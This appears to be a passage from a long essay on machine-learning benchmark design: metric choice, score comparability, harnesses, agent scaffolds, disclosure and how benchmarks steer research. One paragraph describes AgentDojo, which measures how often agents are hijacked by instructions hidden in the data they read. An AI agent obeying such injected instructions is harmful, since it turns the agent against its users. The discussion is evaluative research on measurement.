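The user then fills in a "problem fingerprint", a list of properties such as how rare the class is, how small the structures are and whether some errors are worse than others. The user follows a decision tree based on these properties to choose a set of suitable metrics, including a calibration metric if the predicted probabilities matter.

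The first step alone can prevent a serious mistake. A common metric for segmentation is the Dice score,

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

where $A$ is the set of pixels that the system marked and $B$ the set of correct ones. It is the same as F1 calculated over pixels. Suppose a scan shows one tumour of 1,000 pixels and four of 10 pixels each, and a system marks only the large one, perfectly. Its Dice score is 0.98, but it has missed four tumours out of five. If the doctor needs to know how many tumours there are, the problem belongs under object detection, where recall is 20%.

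The same approach works for the fraud benchmark. The insurer decides on each claim separately, so this is a classification problem. Fraud is rare, so accuracy is a poor choice, and precision is informative only if the test set contains a realistic share of fraudulent claims. Missing a fraud is worse than a false alarm, so the main metric could be the total cost of errors, reported with precision and recall. If the insurer sets its decision threshold based on costs, the benchmark also needs a calibration metric.

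There is some evidence that the procedure has caught on. Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, report that it has gained much support among researchers, and extend its approach from still images to surgical video. They consulted 92 experts over several rounds to draw up a catalogue of pitfalls. In one of their examples, a system's average Dice score over all frames hides much worse results in the two most important phases of the operation. In another, a system that keeps flickering between two phases gets a higher accuracy than one with steadier and more useful output.

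Their review of published papers found that such pitfalls are widespread in surgical AI, and their experiments showed that ignoring the structure of the videos can change which algorithm ranks first. This is good evidence that the problem is common and has consequences. It is weaker evidence that the procedure solves the problem, because several of the same people led both projects, and researchers' support for the procedure is not proof that they now choose better metrics.

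## Making scores comparable across papers

Two papers can use the same metric and still report scores that can't be compared. The fraud model that catches 80% of frauds has an F1 of 0.42 for the fraud class alone. Averaging the F1 scores for frauds and honest claims gives 0.71, and weighting that average by class size gives 0.98. All three versions are in use, and a paper could report any of them as "F1".

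The formula is only one of the settings that have to match. Suppose two teams test the same model on the fraud benchmark:

| Setting | One team | The other team |
|---|---|---|
| Formula variant | F1 for the fraud class | Mean F1 of both classes |
| Preprocessing | Feeds in scanned letters as images | Converts scans to text first |
| Averaging | Pools all claims | Averages car and home claims |
| Threshold | Fixed before the test | Whichever gives the best F1 on the test set |
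| Split | Tests on the latest claims | Tests on a random fifth of the claims |
| Prompt | Asks for a verdict | Shows five solved cases first |
| Attempts | One | Majority of ten |
| Tools | None | A price list for repairs |
| Time and compute | One minute per claim | No limit |

Most of these choices are defensible. The exception is using the best threshold, which nobody could pick in real use without already knowing the answers. But any of these choices can change the score, and a results table usually has room only for the model, the benchmark and the name of the metric.

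### BLEU and its reference implementation

For years, BLEU scores in machine translation were hard to compare across papers. BLEU counts the words and phrases that a translation shares with a reference. A program must first split both texts into units, and whether it treats "rich-text" as one unit or two can affect the score. Research groups often used their own scripts to split the texts.

In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) scored one system's translations in 12 language directions after three common kinds of text preparation. From German to English, the same translations got 31.2, 31.7 or 33.0. The gap between a direction's highest and lowest scores averaged about 1 point, which was more than many papers reported as an improvement. From English to Finnish, using two reference translations instead of one raised another score from 22.0 to 25.3. The test set could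 also be ambiguous, because the 2014 English–German set exists in two versions, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences, and many researchers didn't know that.

Readers could rarely correct for any of this. Post tried to work out which settings seven well-cited papers had used and couldn't tell for four. One of the four was the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

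Post's remedy was a program called SacreBLEU. The user supplies unprocessed translations, and SacreBLEU downloads the test set, prepares the text and prints a short line with all the settings and its own version number, which authors can paste into their paper. The main idea is that users never handle the reference translations themselves. Post modelled this on research into parsing (the automatic analysis of grammar), where a shared scoring program had made results comparable for decades by fixing details such as whether punctuation counts.

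*TensorBLEU* (2025) still calls SacreBLEU the gold standard for published scores, but SacreBLEU makes scores comparable only if people use it and report their settings. *Code to Comment "Translation"* (2020), a study of programs that write comments for computer code, found several versions of BLEU still in use two years after SacreBLEU was introduced. SacreBLEU's default can also be wrong for unusual text, such as glosses, which are written labels for signs. In *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022), one output scored 25.61 with the default way of splitting text and 10.18 with splitting turned off, as the paper recommends for glosses. BLEU is erratic on a single sentence, so the typical difference may be smaller.

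### One name for different quantities

Researchers who disagreed about BLEU settings at least wanted to measure the same thing. In AI safety, benchmarks can use one name for different quantities. Solanke (2026), in *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, catalogued 195 safety benchmarks from 2018 to 2026, with a separate entry for the definition of each metric. Some of the clashes are:

| Name | Benchmark | What the number covers |
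|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | SimpleQA | Correct answers to short factual questions |
| Accuracy | RuLES | Obedience to explicit rules |
| F1 | GuardEval | An average over classes |
| F1 | MiniCheck | Detection at the level of single claims |
| Safety score | NESSiE | Keeping forbidden information secret |
| Safety score | CASTLE | Safety tailored to the individual user |
| Safety score | MedSafetyBench | A weighted score for medical safety |

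Similarly, some attack success rates count every successful attack, while others count each strategy once or grade the severity of the result.

Solanke didn't count how often such clashes occur, so the catalogue doesn't show whether they are typical. Some are also fairly harmless, since most readers know that "accuracy" depends on the questions. "Safety score" is more misleading because it sounds like it measures a single property of a model.

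How a metric is defined can change the ranking of models even within one benchmark. AgentDojo tests whether attackers can hijack an AI agent through instructions hidden in the data it reads. Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, recalculated its attack success rate from the same recorded outcomes under five definitions. The published definition gives 20.8% for Gemini 2.0 and 27.2% for GPT-4o-mini. Another, which takes into account whether the agent completed the user's own task, gives 32.0% and 19.7%, reversing their order, though Qin and Tong consider this definition disputable. Claude 3.5 had the lowest rate under all five.

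### The audit of geospatial models

The broadest evidence on how far published scores disagree comes from research on geospatial foundation models, which are neural networks that are trained on large amounts of satellite imagery and can be adapted to tasks like mapping crops or floods. Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, audited 152 papers from 2019 to 2025. They used language models to extract the results, and a team member checked cases where two extractions differed.

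The papers used 401 different benchmarks. The three most popular accounted for only 10.6% of all evaluations, and 50 of 143 papers (35%) used none of the ten most popular. This fragmentation isn't improving, since the number of benchmarks that appear in only one paper rose from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025.

To find out whether papers agree when they do overlap, the team grouped results that had the same model, benchmark, metric and stated type of evaluation. At least two papers reported a score for 252 of these combinations:

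| Gap between highest and lowest score | Combinations |
|---|---|
| At least 5 points | 47 (18.7%) |
| At least 10 points | 18 (7.1%) |
| More than 20 points | 6 (2.4%) |

The median gap was only 0.1 points, so most published scores agree closely. Some of that agreement probably comes from papers copying scores from one another instead of repeating the experiment. Independent runs may therefore disagree more often than published scores do.

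One of the largest gaps is for the model CROMA on a benchmark for mapping cashew plantations. One paper reports an mIoU of 30.1 and another reports 62.2. This metric is the overlap between the marked and correct areas divided by the total area they cover together, averaged over classes. The audit classes both results as linear probes, in which researchers leave the trained model unchanged and train only a small component on top of it, called the decoder. The paper with the higher score used a decoder called UPerNet, but the papers don't give enough detail to tell whether the decoders matched. The same paper also has the higher score in two more of the ten largest gaps, for other models on the same benchmark, so a consistent difference in setup is a more likely explanation than chance.

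In the audit, Corley and colleagues matched results by the labels in the papers, but a label like "linear probe" doesn't specify the decoder, the image size or many other details. The 47 gaps are therefore not 47 failed replications, and the audit can't show which score in a pair is right. In one case, the scores listed for ResNet-50 match an earlier paper's scores for the smaller ResNet-18, so the two results may not come from the same model.

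The team also compares the gaps with the variation between repeated runs, but its figure of about 1 point is for classification. Papers rarely report this variation for mapping tasks like the cashew benchmark. The extraction of results from papers is another weakness. When five people checked a sample of 37 papers, a majority endorsed 30 of 35 extracted results, and most disagreements were about the protocol labels that the grouping depends on.

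Still, a reader who finds two scores in two papers usually can't tell whether the model or the setup made the difference. Corley and colleagues propose six remedies:

- Release the model's weights (its trained parameters) under a named licence, or explain why not. In the audit, 39% of papers released none.
- Test on a shared core of benchmarks that suit the model's inputs and claimed uses.
- Mark each score of a rival model as copied, with its source, or as rerun, with the settings.
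- Report the variation over at least three complete runs where this is affordable, and otherwise say that the score comes from a single run.
- Build one shared harness, with versioned tasks and automatic checks of submissions.
- Separate the causes of an improvement. A paper that changes the training data along with the model design or training method should include a comparison with the data held fixed. Of 126 papers that named their training data, 94 used a combination that no other paper used.

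Marking copied scores is the easiest of these, and it would let readers discount both false agreement and false disagreement. The shared core is the most contentious, because researchers may tune their models to it. To counter this, the team proposes updating the core regularly and adding tests from new places and dates.

### What a harness fixes and what it can't

A harness is software that runs systems on a benchmark and scores them under a fixed protocol. SacreBLEU fixes only the scoring, while a harness can also fix the prompts, the method for extracting a model's answer, the averaging and the task version. lm-eval is a widely used harness for language models. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes its developers' experience.

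A comparison of three programs for running MMLU found that they gave widely different scores and even ranked models differently. One source of confusion is how to combine results from MMLU's 57 subjects. The official score pools all the questions, but some people average the subject scores instead, which changes the result by several points. In ARC, a set of science questions, almost all the questions have four options, but one has five. Anyone who rebuilds a test from its description in a paper has to get dozens of such details right, while a shared harness requires only one team to do so.

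But a harness also reproduces a benchmark's faults. If the answer key is wrong, the harness grades every model against the same wrong answers. Corley and colleagues give the example of satellite images split at random, where training and test images may come from neighbouring fields. The similarity between those images can inflate test scores, and a harness would reproduce the inflated scores each time.

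A harness also can't run models that their developers keep private. Once a harness becomes the standard, people can optimise for its quirks. Biderman and colleagues report that some developers trained their models to match the separator characters in a particular version of lm-eval.

Working code also doesn't preserve the evidence for old results. Qin and Tong examined 124 evaluations in Inspect Evals, a large public collection created by the UK AI Security Institute and two partners. For 110 of them, they couldn't reconstruct a published claim from the material provided, often because the original outputs or the judge's decisions were missing. Rerunning the code would produce new results, which can't confirm how the old ones were calculated. Their standard is strict, and a missing record doesn't mean the published result was wrong.

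### The same model with different agent software

For agents, the scaffold around the model is another setting. Many papers also call the scaffold a harness, so readers may confuse it with the software that runs the benchmark.

Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench with OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, and with the benchmark's standard one, Terminus-2. Under the normal time limits, the model scored about 20 percentage points higher with Codex. When the team allowed up to 32 times as long, most of the gap disappeared. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, it shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex's advantage was therefore mainly speed, which matters to a user in a hurry, but the original gap would have misled anyone who wanted to know which tasks the agents could do at all. Across the study, more than half of all failed attempts had run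 out of time.

Scores also depended on the version of the benchmark. Buchanan and colleagues found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and released a repaired version, 2.1. In 12 of the 28, a software package, website or something else outside the benchmark had changed since its release. When the team tested 19 agents on both versions, scores changed by up to 12 points and ranks by up to three places, although the overall order stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958.

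Part of the solution is to hold resources constant. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), official entries to Terminal-Bench 2.0 had to include five attempts at each task and leave the limits on time, processors, memory and storage unchanged, though entrants still chose their own scaffold.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that among leading models of similar strength, the scaffold often matters more than the model. On SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another when they used the same scaffold. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, rose from 45.9% to 55.4% when it used Claude Code instead. These figures are second-hand, from a public leaderboard, and cover only one change of scaffold. The creators of Terminal-Bench, however, found that the choice of model matters more than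 the scaffold on average.

Smaller experiments agree with Zhang and colleagues, but their results are less certain than they look. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing one scaffold setting on tau-bench lowered GPT-4o's score from 66.7% to 40.0%. But each test had only 15 tasks, and another model's score rose from 73.3% to 86.7% when the same test was repeated with nothing changed. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether four models followed banking rules. A Qwen model came first (93.6%) when the scaffold included a reviewer, and last (82.1%) when the model had to search for the bank's policy. The margins of error overlapped between neighbouring models, so the exact ranks are unreliable.

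It is therefore unsettled whether scaffolds generally matter more than models, and the answer seems to depend on the benchmark. Hardy and colleagues estimated how similarly two scaffolds would rank the same models, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and got values from 0.15 to 0.85. There is much better evidence for the narrower claim that scores from different scaffolds don't show which model is better unless somebody has measured the scaffold's effect.

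### What benchmark papers disclose

Readers could allow for many of these differences if papers described them. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* with two reports that gave the same model scores about ten points apart on SWE-bench Verified. After an afternoon of reading, they still didn't know which to cite. The reported runs used different scaffolds, and it was unclear which version of the official scaffold was involved.

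They then scored 12 well-known benchmark papers on five kinds of information, with 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none:

| Information | Eight agent benchmarks | Four older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold, tools, stopping rule and environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
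| Counts of each type of failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Mean score per paper | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the agent papers reported what it cost to run the models, so a reader can't tell whether a score took one attempt or a thousand. None identified the exact software environment either. Several gave its name, but the owner can later assign that name to different software.

The audit is small, and the one person who did the scoring was inconsistent about cost. MBPP, an older benchmark, got full marks for reporting the computing used in training, while SWE-bench got zero even though it also reported training time. The gap between the groups remains when cost is left out, with means of 0.47 and 0.71. The audit covers the papers that introduced the benchmarks, and later papers that report results on them may disclose more or less.

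Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements, so they recommend automated reporting over stricter peer review. After every run, the software would write a small file listing the versions, settings, costs and failures. The file should also include the date, because companies sometimes change the model behind a name like "gpt-4o" without announcing it.

### Identical settings or each system's best

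Full disclosure does not determine which settings to use. One view is that every system should get the same prompt, tools and budget, so that only the system differs. The other is that each should get the settings that suit it best, because that is how people will use it.

Identical settings can still favor some models over others, as Biderman and colleagues found when they tested five models on ARC with two common prompt styles. In one, the harness compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each answer. In the other, the prompt lists the options and the model picks a letter.

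| Model | Score with answer text | Score with lettered options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% |

Mistral-7B leads Falcon-7B by 10 points under one prompt and by 46 under the other. With lettered options, Falcon scores close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the test mostly shows that it can't handle the format. When each model gets its better prompt, the lead is 32 points. Newer models probably handle both formats better, but other fixed test conditions, such as a time limit, can favour one agent in the same way.

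When each model is scored at its best settings, the score partly depends on how much effort went into finding them. A developer may try a hundred prompts for its own model and two for a rival's. Corley and colleagues suspect that some of the gaps they report arose in a similar way, with teams tuning other people's models less thoroughly than the original developers did. If a developer picks the prompt that scores highest on the test items, that score also overstates how well the model will do on new ones.

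Zhang and colleagues accept two designs for comparing models. In the first, everyone uses one published scaffold, and the ranking holds only for that scaffold. In the second, the evaluators run every model with several scaffolds and report how much each factor matters. This supports a broader conclusion but requires many more runs. A less demanding compromise is to let each team tune its system on separate development items, with the same number of trial runs for everyone.

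MLPerf, a set of benchmarks that measure how fast computer systems train and run neural networks, handles a similar choice with two divisions, whose results it reports separately. In the closed division, entrants must use a model equivalent to a reference model, so the results compare hardware and software. In the open division, they may change the model or the training method. Most benchmarks compare models instead, so they hold everything else fixed.

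The fraud benchmark could work the same way. Its closed division would give every model the same prompt, one attempt, no tools and a minute per claim. Its open division would accept any complete system that costs no more than, say, ten cents per claim and whose settings are all published. An insurer that wants to buy a finished product should look at the open results. If it plans to put a model into its own software, the closed results are a better starting point, but it should rerun the best few models with that software before choosing one.

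## How design choices steer research

An insurer that relies on a flawed benchmark may buy the wrong model. When hundreds of research groups rely on the same benchmark, its flaws can also affect which models anyone builds, because researchers keep working on methods that score well.

### From one benchmark to a field's methods

Imagine that researchers adopt a public fraud benchmark with the narrow definition, under which only invented losses are fraud. Model A catches 90% of those and model B catches 50%. The next few years could go like this:

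1. A well-known paper uses the benchmark, so later papers need a score on it to be comparable.
2. Reviewers judge new methods by that score. They reject a paper that builds on model B because model B is 40 points behind.
3. Other groups take model A's code, settings and trained weights and improve them. Nobody does the same for model B.
4. Work on inflated bills stops, because the benchmark counts catching one as a false alarm.

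Model A's successors may eventually beat model B by a wide margin on the benchmark and still miss most inflated bills. Model B's approach would look outdated, although it caught more fraud than model A did.

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, describe the same steps in real research. Reviewers often complain that a method wasn't tested on a certain dataset or isn't the best on it, so researchers learn to pick the safe datasets. A completely new approach then has to compete with methods that others have tuned for years. Much of this is researchers' own experience, which is weaker evidence than a measurement, but in some cases the effect on methods is visible.

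### A task, a dataset and a metric

GLUE steers research through its task definition. By Dehghani and colleagues' count, seven of its eight tasks require a model to relate two or more texts, such as a question and a possible answer. That suits transformers that read both texts together and can connect any word in one with any word in the other. These models are slow at comparing one question with a million documents because they have to run a million times. A model that processes each text separately can store its results for the documents and reuse them, but GLUE scores don't reflect this advantage.

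Dehghani and colleagues found that every paper with more than 500 citations that tried to improve pretrained language models reported results on GLUE. The successful methods of the time therefore all had to do well on it. Dehghani and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks, an older design, would have got more attention if the tasks had been different, but their finding doesn't show that other tasks would have produced other methods.

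In 2012 an eight-layer neural network beat all other methods on ImageNet by a wide margin, which Quanta Magazine treats as the start of the deep learning revolution. The dataset's size, about a thousand training pictures for each of a thousand classes, probably helped, since neural networks need many examples. Moritz Hardt, writing for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, says that researchers often tried new designs on CIFAR-10 first and tested only the promising ones on ImageNet. CIFAR-10 contains tiny pictures from ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, so a design that did badly on those might never be tried on ImageNet.

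Benchmark datasets now influence training more directly. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) presents a method that scores a sample of web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions. A classifier learns to predict these scores and then filters billions of documents. The choice of benchmark questions therefore affects which documents a model is trained on, and documents about subjects the benchmark leaves out are likely to be filtered out.

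The clearest example for metrics is text generation. A language model normally learns by making the reference text more probable. Researchers noticed that the tests used BLEU or ROUGE instead, and *EMO* (2023) describes how many of them put the metric itself into training. The model then learns to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q_\theta}[f(x)]$$

where $Q_\theta$ is the distribution of texts that the model produces and $f$ is the evaluation metric. If $f$ is word overlap, the model gets no reward for a correct answer in other words. Here the metric changed the method by design. Whether the texts got worse is a separate question, but Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Learning Yet?*, cite cases in which people ranked translations differently from BLEU.

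### How concentrated research is

A benchmark can steer a field only if much of the field uses it. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured this with data from Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine-learning papers. Their main analysis covers 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as face recognition. For each task they calculated the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality:

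$$G = \frac{n}{n-1} \cdot \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of datasets, $x_i$ is the number of times papers used dataset $i$, and $\bar{x}$ is the average. $G$ is 0 if papers use all datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. If a task has four datasets, one used 28 times and the others 4 times each, its Gini coefficient is 0.60, which was the median across tasks in 2020. After allowing for the size and age of the tasks, Koch and colleagues estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020.

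They also examined where the datasets came from:

| Median across tasks | All tasks | Computer vision | Language processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset use that relied on another task's datasets | 57.8% | 71.9% | 27.4% |
| Datasets created for the task itself | 62.5% | 53.3% | 76.0% |

Most tasks had plenty of datasets of their own, but researchers often preferred well-known ones made for other tasks. Only 7.5% of image-generation papers tested their methods on datasets made for that purpose. Across the whole catalogue, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for over half of dataset use. Language processing was the exception, with more datasets made for its own tasks and little or no clear rise in concentration.

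Volunteers compiled part of the catalogue, and some of its links between papers and datasets are wrong, but the trend held in several checks. Concentration isn't bad in itself, because researchers can compare methods only if they use the same datasets. Borrowing a dataset from another task is also fine if it suits the new one.

Later figures cover single fields and use different measures, so they can't show whether the trend continued. According to *LAND* (2026), most papers that introduce a dataset for neuromorphic computing, which imitates the brain, cite only one other such dataset. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) found that 116 of 172 datasets in education research came from earlier publications. Research on satellite images has the opposite problem, with papers scattered over hundreds of benchmarks. Attention may also be concentrating on fewer ideas. *Stronger artificial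 intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) found that inequality among the keywords of AI papers rose sharply after 2017. But the transformer appeared that year, and its success could explain the rise even if benchmarks played no part.

### The benchmark lottery

If methods survive or disappear based on a few benchmarks, it matters how arbitrary the contents of those benchmarks are. SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, has eight tasks, so there are 70 ways to choose four of them. Dehghani and colleagues ranked 55 models by their average score on each set of four, and six different models came first on at least one set. They call this a lottery because a method's success depends partly on which tasks the benchmark's builders happened to include.

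Many of the 55 models were variants of one design, so some changes at the top were probably noise. 49 of the models never won with any selection of four, so the outcome is far from random, and the selection mostly affects which good method wins.

Other benchmarks gave similar results. On Long Range Arena, which tests efficient transformers on long inputs, the overall winner didn't come first on any of the five tasks in the comparison. On VTAB, a collection of 19 image tasks, the team ranked 32 models and measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$:

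$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

$C$ is the number of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite order. The agreement between the ranking on a single task and the ranking on the full benchmark averaged about 0.60, which means the two rankings put 80% of pairs in the same order. For some tasks the agreement was negative, so methods that did well on them tended to do badly overall.

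This is good evidence that the choice of tasks affects which model ranks first. It is only indirect evidence about the effect on research, because we can't observe how research would have developed if SuperGLUE had used different tasks.

### Progress that disappeared on inspection

A field can also spend years on methods that were never better than existing ones. Liao and colleagues reviewed 107 papers that criticise evaluation in some part of machine learning, and sorted the failures into two groups. Failures of internal validity make a result wrong even on the benchmark, while failures of external validity mean that progress on the benchmark doesn't carry over to other datasets or to real use.

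| Failure | Validity | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different implementations | Internal | Separate programs for one reinforcement-learning algorithm | Average reward of nearly 2,000 with the best and 500 with another |
| Faulty test set | Internal | 10% of the test images in CIFAR-100 have near-copies in the training data | Scores fall by up to 14% of their value without them |
| Weak baselines | Internal | New recommender systems | A well-tuned older method beat them all |
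| Unsuitable metric | External | A common score for grouping similar images | The score rises with the number of classes, whatever the algorithm does |
| Unsuitable dataset | External | X-rays of collapsed lungs that already show the treatment, a chest drain | Performance falls by over 20% on clinically relevant cases without the drain |

Weak baselines are probably the design choice that most influences the direction of research, because they make a new family of methods look like an advance. In information retrieval, a method from 2004 outperformed every neural method published up to 2019. In graph learning, which deals with networks such as links between people, logistic regression with a few simple features did about as well as neural networks and ran orders of magnitude faster.

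Comparing methods that use different networks and amounts of tuning has a similar effect. Several studies of metric learning, which trains networks to place similar images close together, gave every method the same network and the same amount of tuning. The differences between the best methods almost disappeared, so most of the apparent progress had come from better networks and more tuning. A researcher who believed the published scores would have kept refining the methods, which had contributed little to that progress.

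The review can't show how common these failures are, because it started from papers that had found problems. The findings also don't prove that the newer methods weren't worth pursuing, since a method that only matches an old one may still improve later. But the usual amount of testing gives limited protection against these failures. In a random sample of 103 papers from four leading conferences, more than 65% used three datasets or fewer.

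### The case that rankings carry over

All this makes the success of benchmarks puzzling. Image classification improved enormously while thousands of researchers competed on the same few test sets. Hardt's explanation is that a benchmark's ranking of models carries over to other data. The better of two models on ImageNet is usually also better elsewhere, even though a model's accuracy on ImageNet is a poor predictor of its accuracy elsewhere.

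In theory, even the ranking of models should have been at risk. If $k$ models are tested on the same $n$ items, and each model's builders know the earlier scores, the inflation in scores can grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$ in the worst case. For 500 models and 50,000 images, that is on the order of 10 percentage points.

To see if this had happened, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets by the original recipes. For ImageNet they collected 10,000 pictures from the photo site Flickr, with upload dates close to those of the originals, and had crowd workers check them under the original instructions. For CIFAR-10 they took 2,000 pictures from the collection that the first set came from. Then they ran existing models, from AlexNet to the best of 2018, on the old and new pictures. Some of the ImageNet results were:

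| Model | Accuracy on original images (rank) | Accuracy on new images (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% (1) | 72.2% (3) |
| NASNet | 82.5% (4) | 72.2% (1) |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% (21) | 67.0% (21) |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% (43) | 61.9% (44) |
| AlexNet | 56.5% (64) | 44.0% (64) |

The loss was equivalent to about five years of progress. If it came from fitting the old test images, later models should have lost the most, because their builders had seen the most earlier scores. They lost slightly less. A straight line describes the results well:

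$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2\%$$

Each one-point gain on the old images therefore came with a gain of 1.11 points on the new ones, and on CIFAR-10 the figure was 1.69. With 10,000 images, the margin of error is at most about ±1 point, so chance can't explain the drop. The likely cause is that the new images were slightly harder. When the team kept only the easiest candidates, the models got almost exactly their original scores.

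In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt give another reason why accuracy depends so much on how a dataset's images are chosen. ImageNet's builders chose pictures by looking at them, which favoured stereotypical views. Models trained on ImageNet do much worse on pictures chosen by caption alone.

The replication is limited because all the models had trained on ImageNet and the new pictures came from the same source. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) therefore built ImageNot, a dataset as different from ImageNet as they could make it while keeping the same size of 1,000 classes with 1,000 pictures each. ImageNet has 147 kinds of dog, while ImageNot has unrelated classes such as "cleats" and "batter", none of them from ImageNet. A program chose the pictures from a huge web collection by comparing their captions with dictionary definitions, and no human checked the labels.

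The researchers trained nine well-known architectures (network designs) from scratch on ImageNot, from AlexNet to recent transformers. To avoid biasing the results towards the known ranking, they fixed the number of tuning runs per architecture in advance and widened the range of settings only if a model failed to train. The nine architectures ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the relative gains matched. The best model was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets, and the correlation between the two sets of relative scores was 0.99.

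Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that a field built around ImageNot could have made the same advances, which goes a bit further than their experiment shows. The nine architectures are famous because they did well on ImageNet. A design that did badly on ImageNet but would have done very well on ImageNot would have been abandoned, so it couldn't be among the nine. The experiment is strong evidence that the winners on ImageNet were real improvements in image classification, but weaker evidence that no better designs were lost.

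According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, models on ImageNet also rank in largely the same order whether evaluators count only a model's first guess, accept any of its first five, or allow several correct labels. This holds even though about 20% of the pictures have several plausible labels.

### Where rankings stop carrying over

*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) scored models against improved labels and found that the new scores tracked the original ones closely for the weaker half of the models, but less closely for the stronger half. Several models already matched the new labels better than the original labels did. Further gains on the original benchmark may therefore come partly from learning the mistakes in its labels.

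The link between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on other datasets also weakens when the images are very different. Liao and colleagues cite a study of CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, in which training on ImageNet first helped, but models with higher ImageNet accuracy were not likely to do better on the X-rays than models with lower accuracy. Salaudeen and Hardt mention earlier work in which rankings carried over less consistently to some small, old datasets. *LOVM* (2023), which studies how to choose among models that link images with text, found that a fixed ImageNet ranking did not reflect how the models' order changed from dataset to dataset.

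Language models are harder to compare because each developer chooses its own training data. On ImageNet, everyone trained on the same pictures, so a better score usually meant a better method. A language model can score higher because it was trained on similar questions, even if no test items leaked. Hardt compares such a model to a weaker student who has crammed for the exam. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this training on the test task and consider it legitimate, but show that it distorts comparisons. When they gave old and new models the same extra training for the task, accuracy rose with scale in the same way for both, so much of the newer models' apparent advantage had come from better preparation.

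Outsiders usually can't correct for this from published information. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) looked at 30 language models and found that the developers of 23 reported scores on public tests without adequately disclosing how much of the test data was in the training data. Even a full report of overlap wouldn't show whether a model had been trained on similar questions.

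Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, measured how much models' preparation for a benchmark affects their rankings. Across 61 language models and 24 benchmarks, the average Kendall's $\tau$ between two benchmarks was 0.52, so they ranked 76% of model pairs in the same order. When the researchers trained every model on each benchmark's training data before testing it, the average $\tau$ rose to 0.76, or 88% of pairs in the same order.

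The gain is large, but the procedure measures how good a model can become at a task rather than how good it already is. This is useful to a company that plans to train the model further, but an insurer that wants to use a model without further training should test it as it is. The procedure also needs training data for each benchmark and permission to train each model. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) removes the first requirement with a form of reinforcement learning that uses no training set, and reports that rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another set of mathematics problems, became much more consistent.

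Two ways of changing the tests have their own problems. A dynamic benchmark keeps adding items that current models get wrong, to keep researchers from fitting their models to a fixed test. Hardt's group proved that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Builders can also select the tasks that best reproduce the full benchmark's ranking of existing agents. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), one such method had an average rank correlation of 0.99 with the full benchmark on Terminal-Bench. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, the correlation fell to 0.48 in the worst case, when the agents had changed.

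### Which flaws change the ranking

A simple model explains much of this pattern. Write the measured score of system $i$ as

$$m_i = g(a_i) + b_i$$

where $a_i$ is its true ability, $g$ is a rising function that applies to every system, and $b_i$ is a bonus or penalty that only this system gets. Harder pictures change $g$, which can move every score by ten points and leave the order alone. If system $i$ is better than system $j$, the benchmark puts them in the wrong order only when

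$$b_j - b_i > g(a_i) - g(a_j)$$

so a flaw is dangerous when it helps some systems more than others, and most dangerous between close rivals. In the LeakScale experiment, exposure to the answers was worth more than the gap between many neighbours on a leaderboard.

| Flaw | Usual effect on the ranking | When this doesn't hold |
|---|---|---|
| Random label errors | Small | Leading systems are close to the maximum score |
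| Items slightly easier or harder than real cases | Small | Nearly every system gets them all right, or all wrong |
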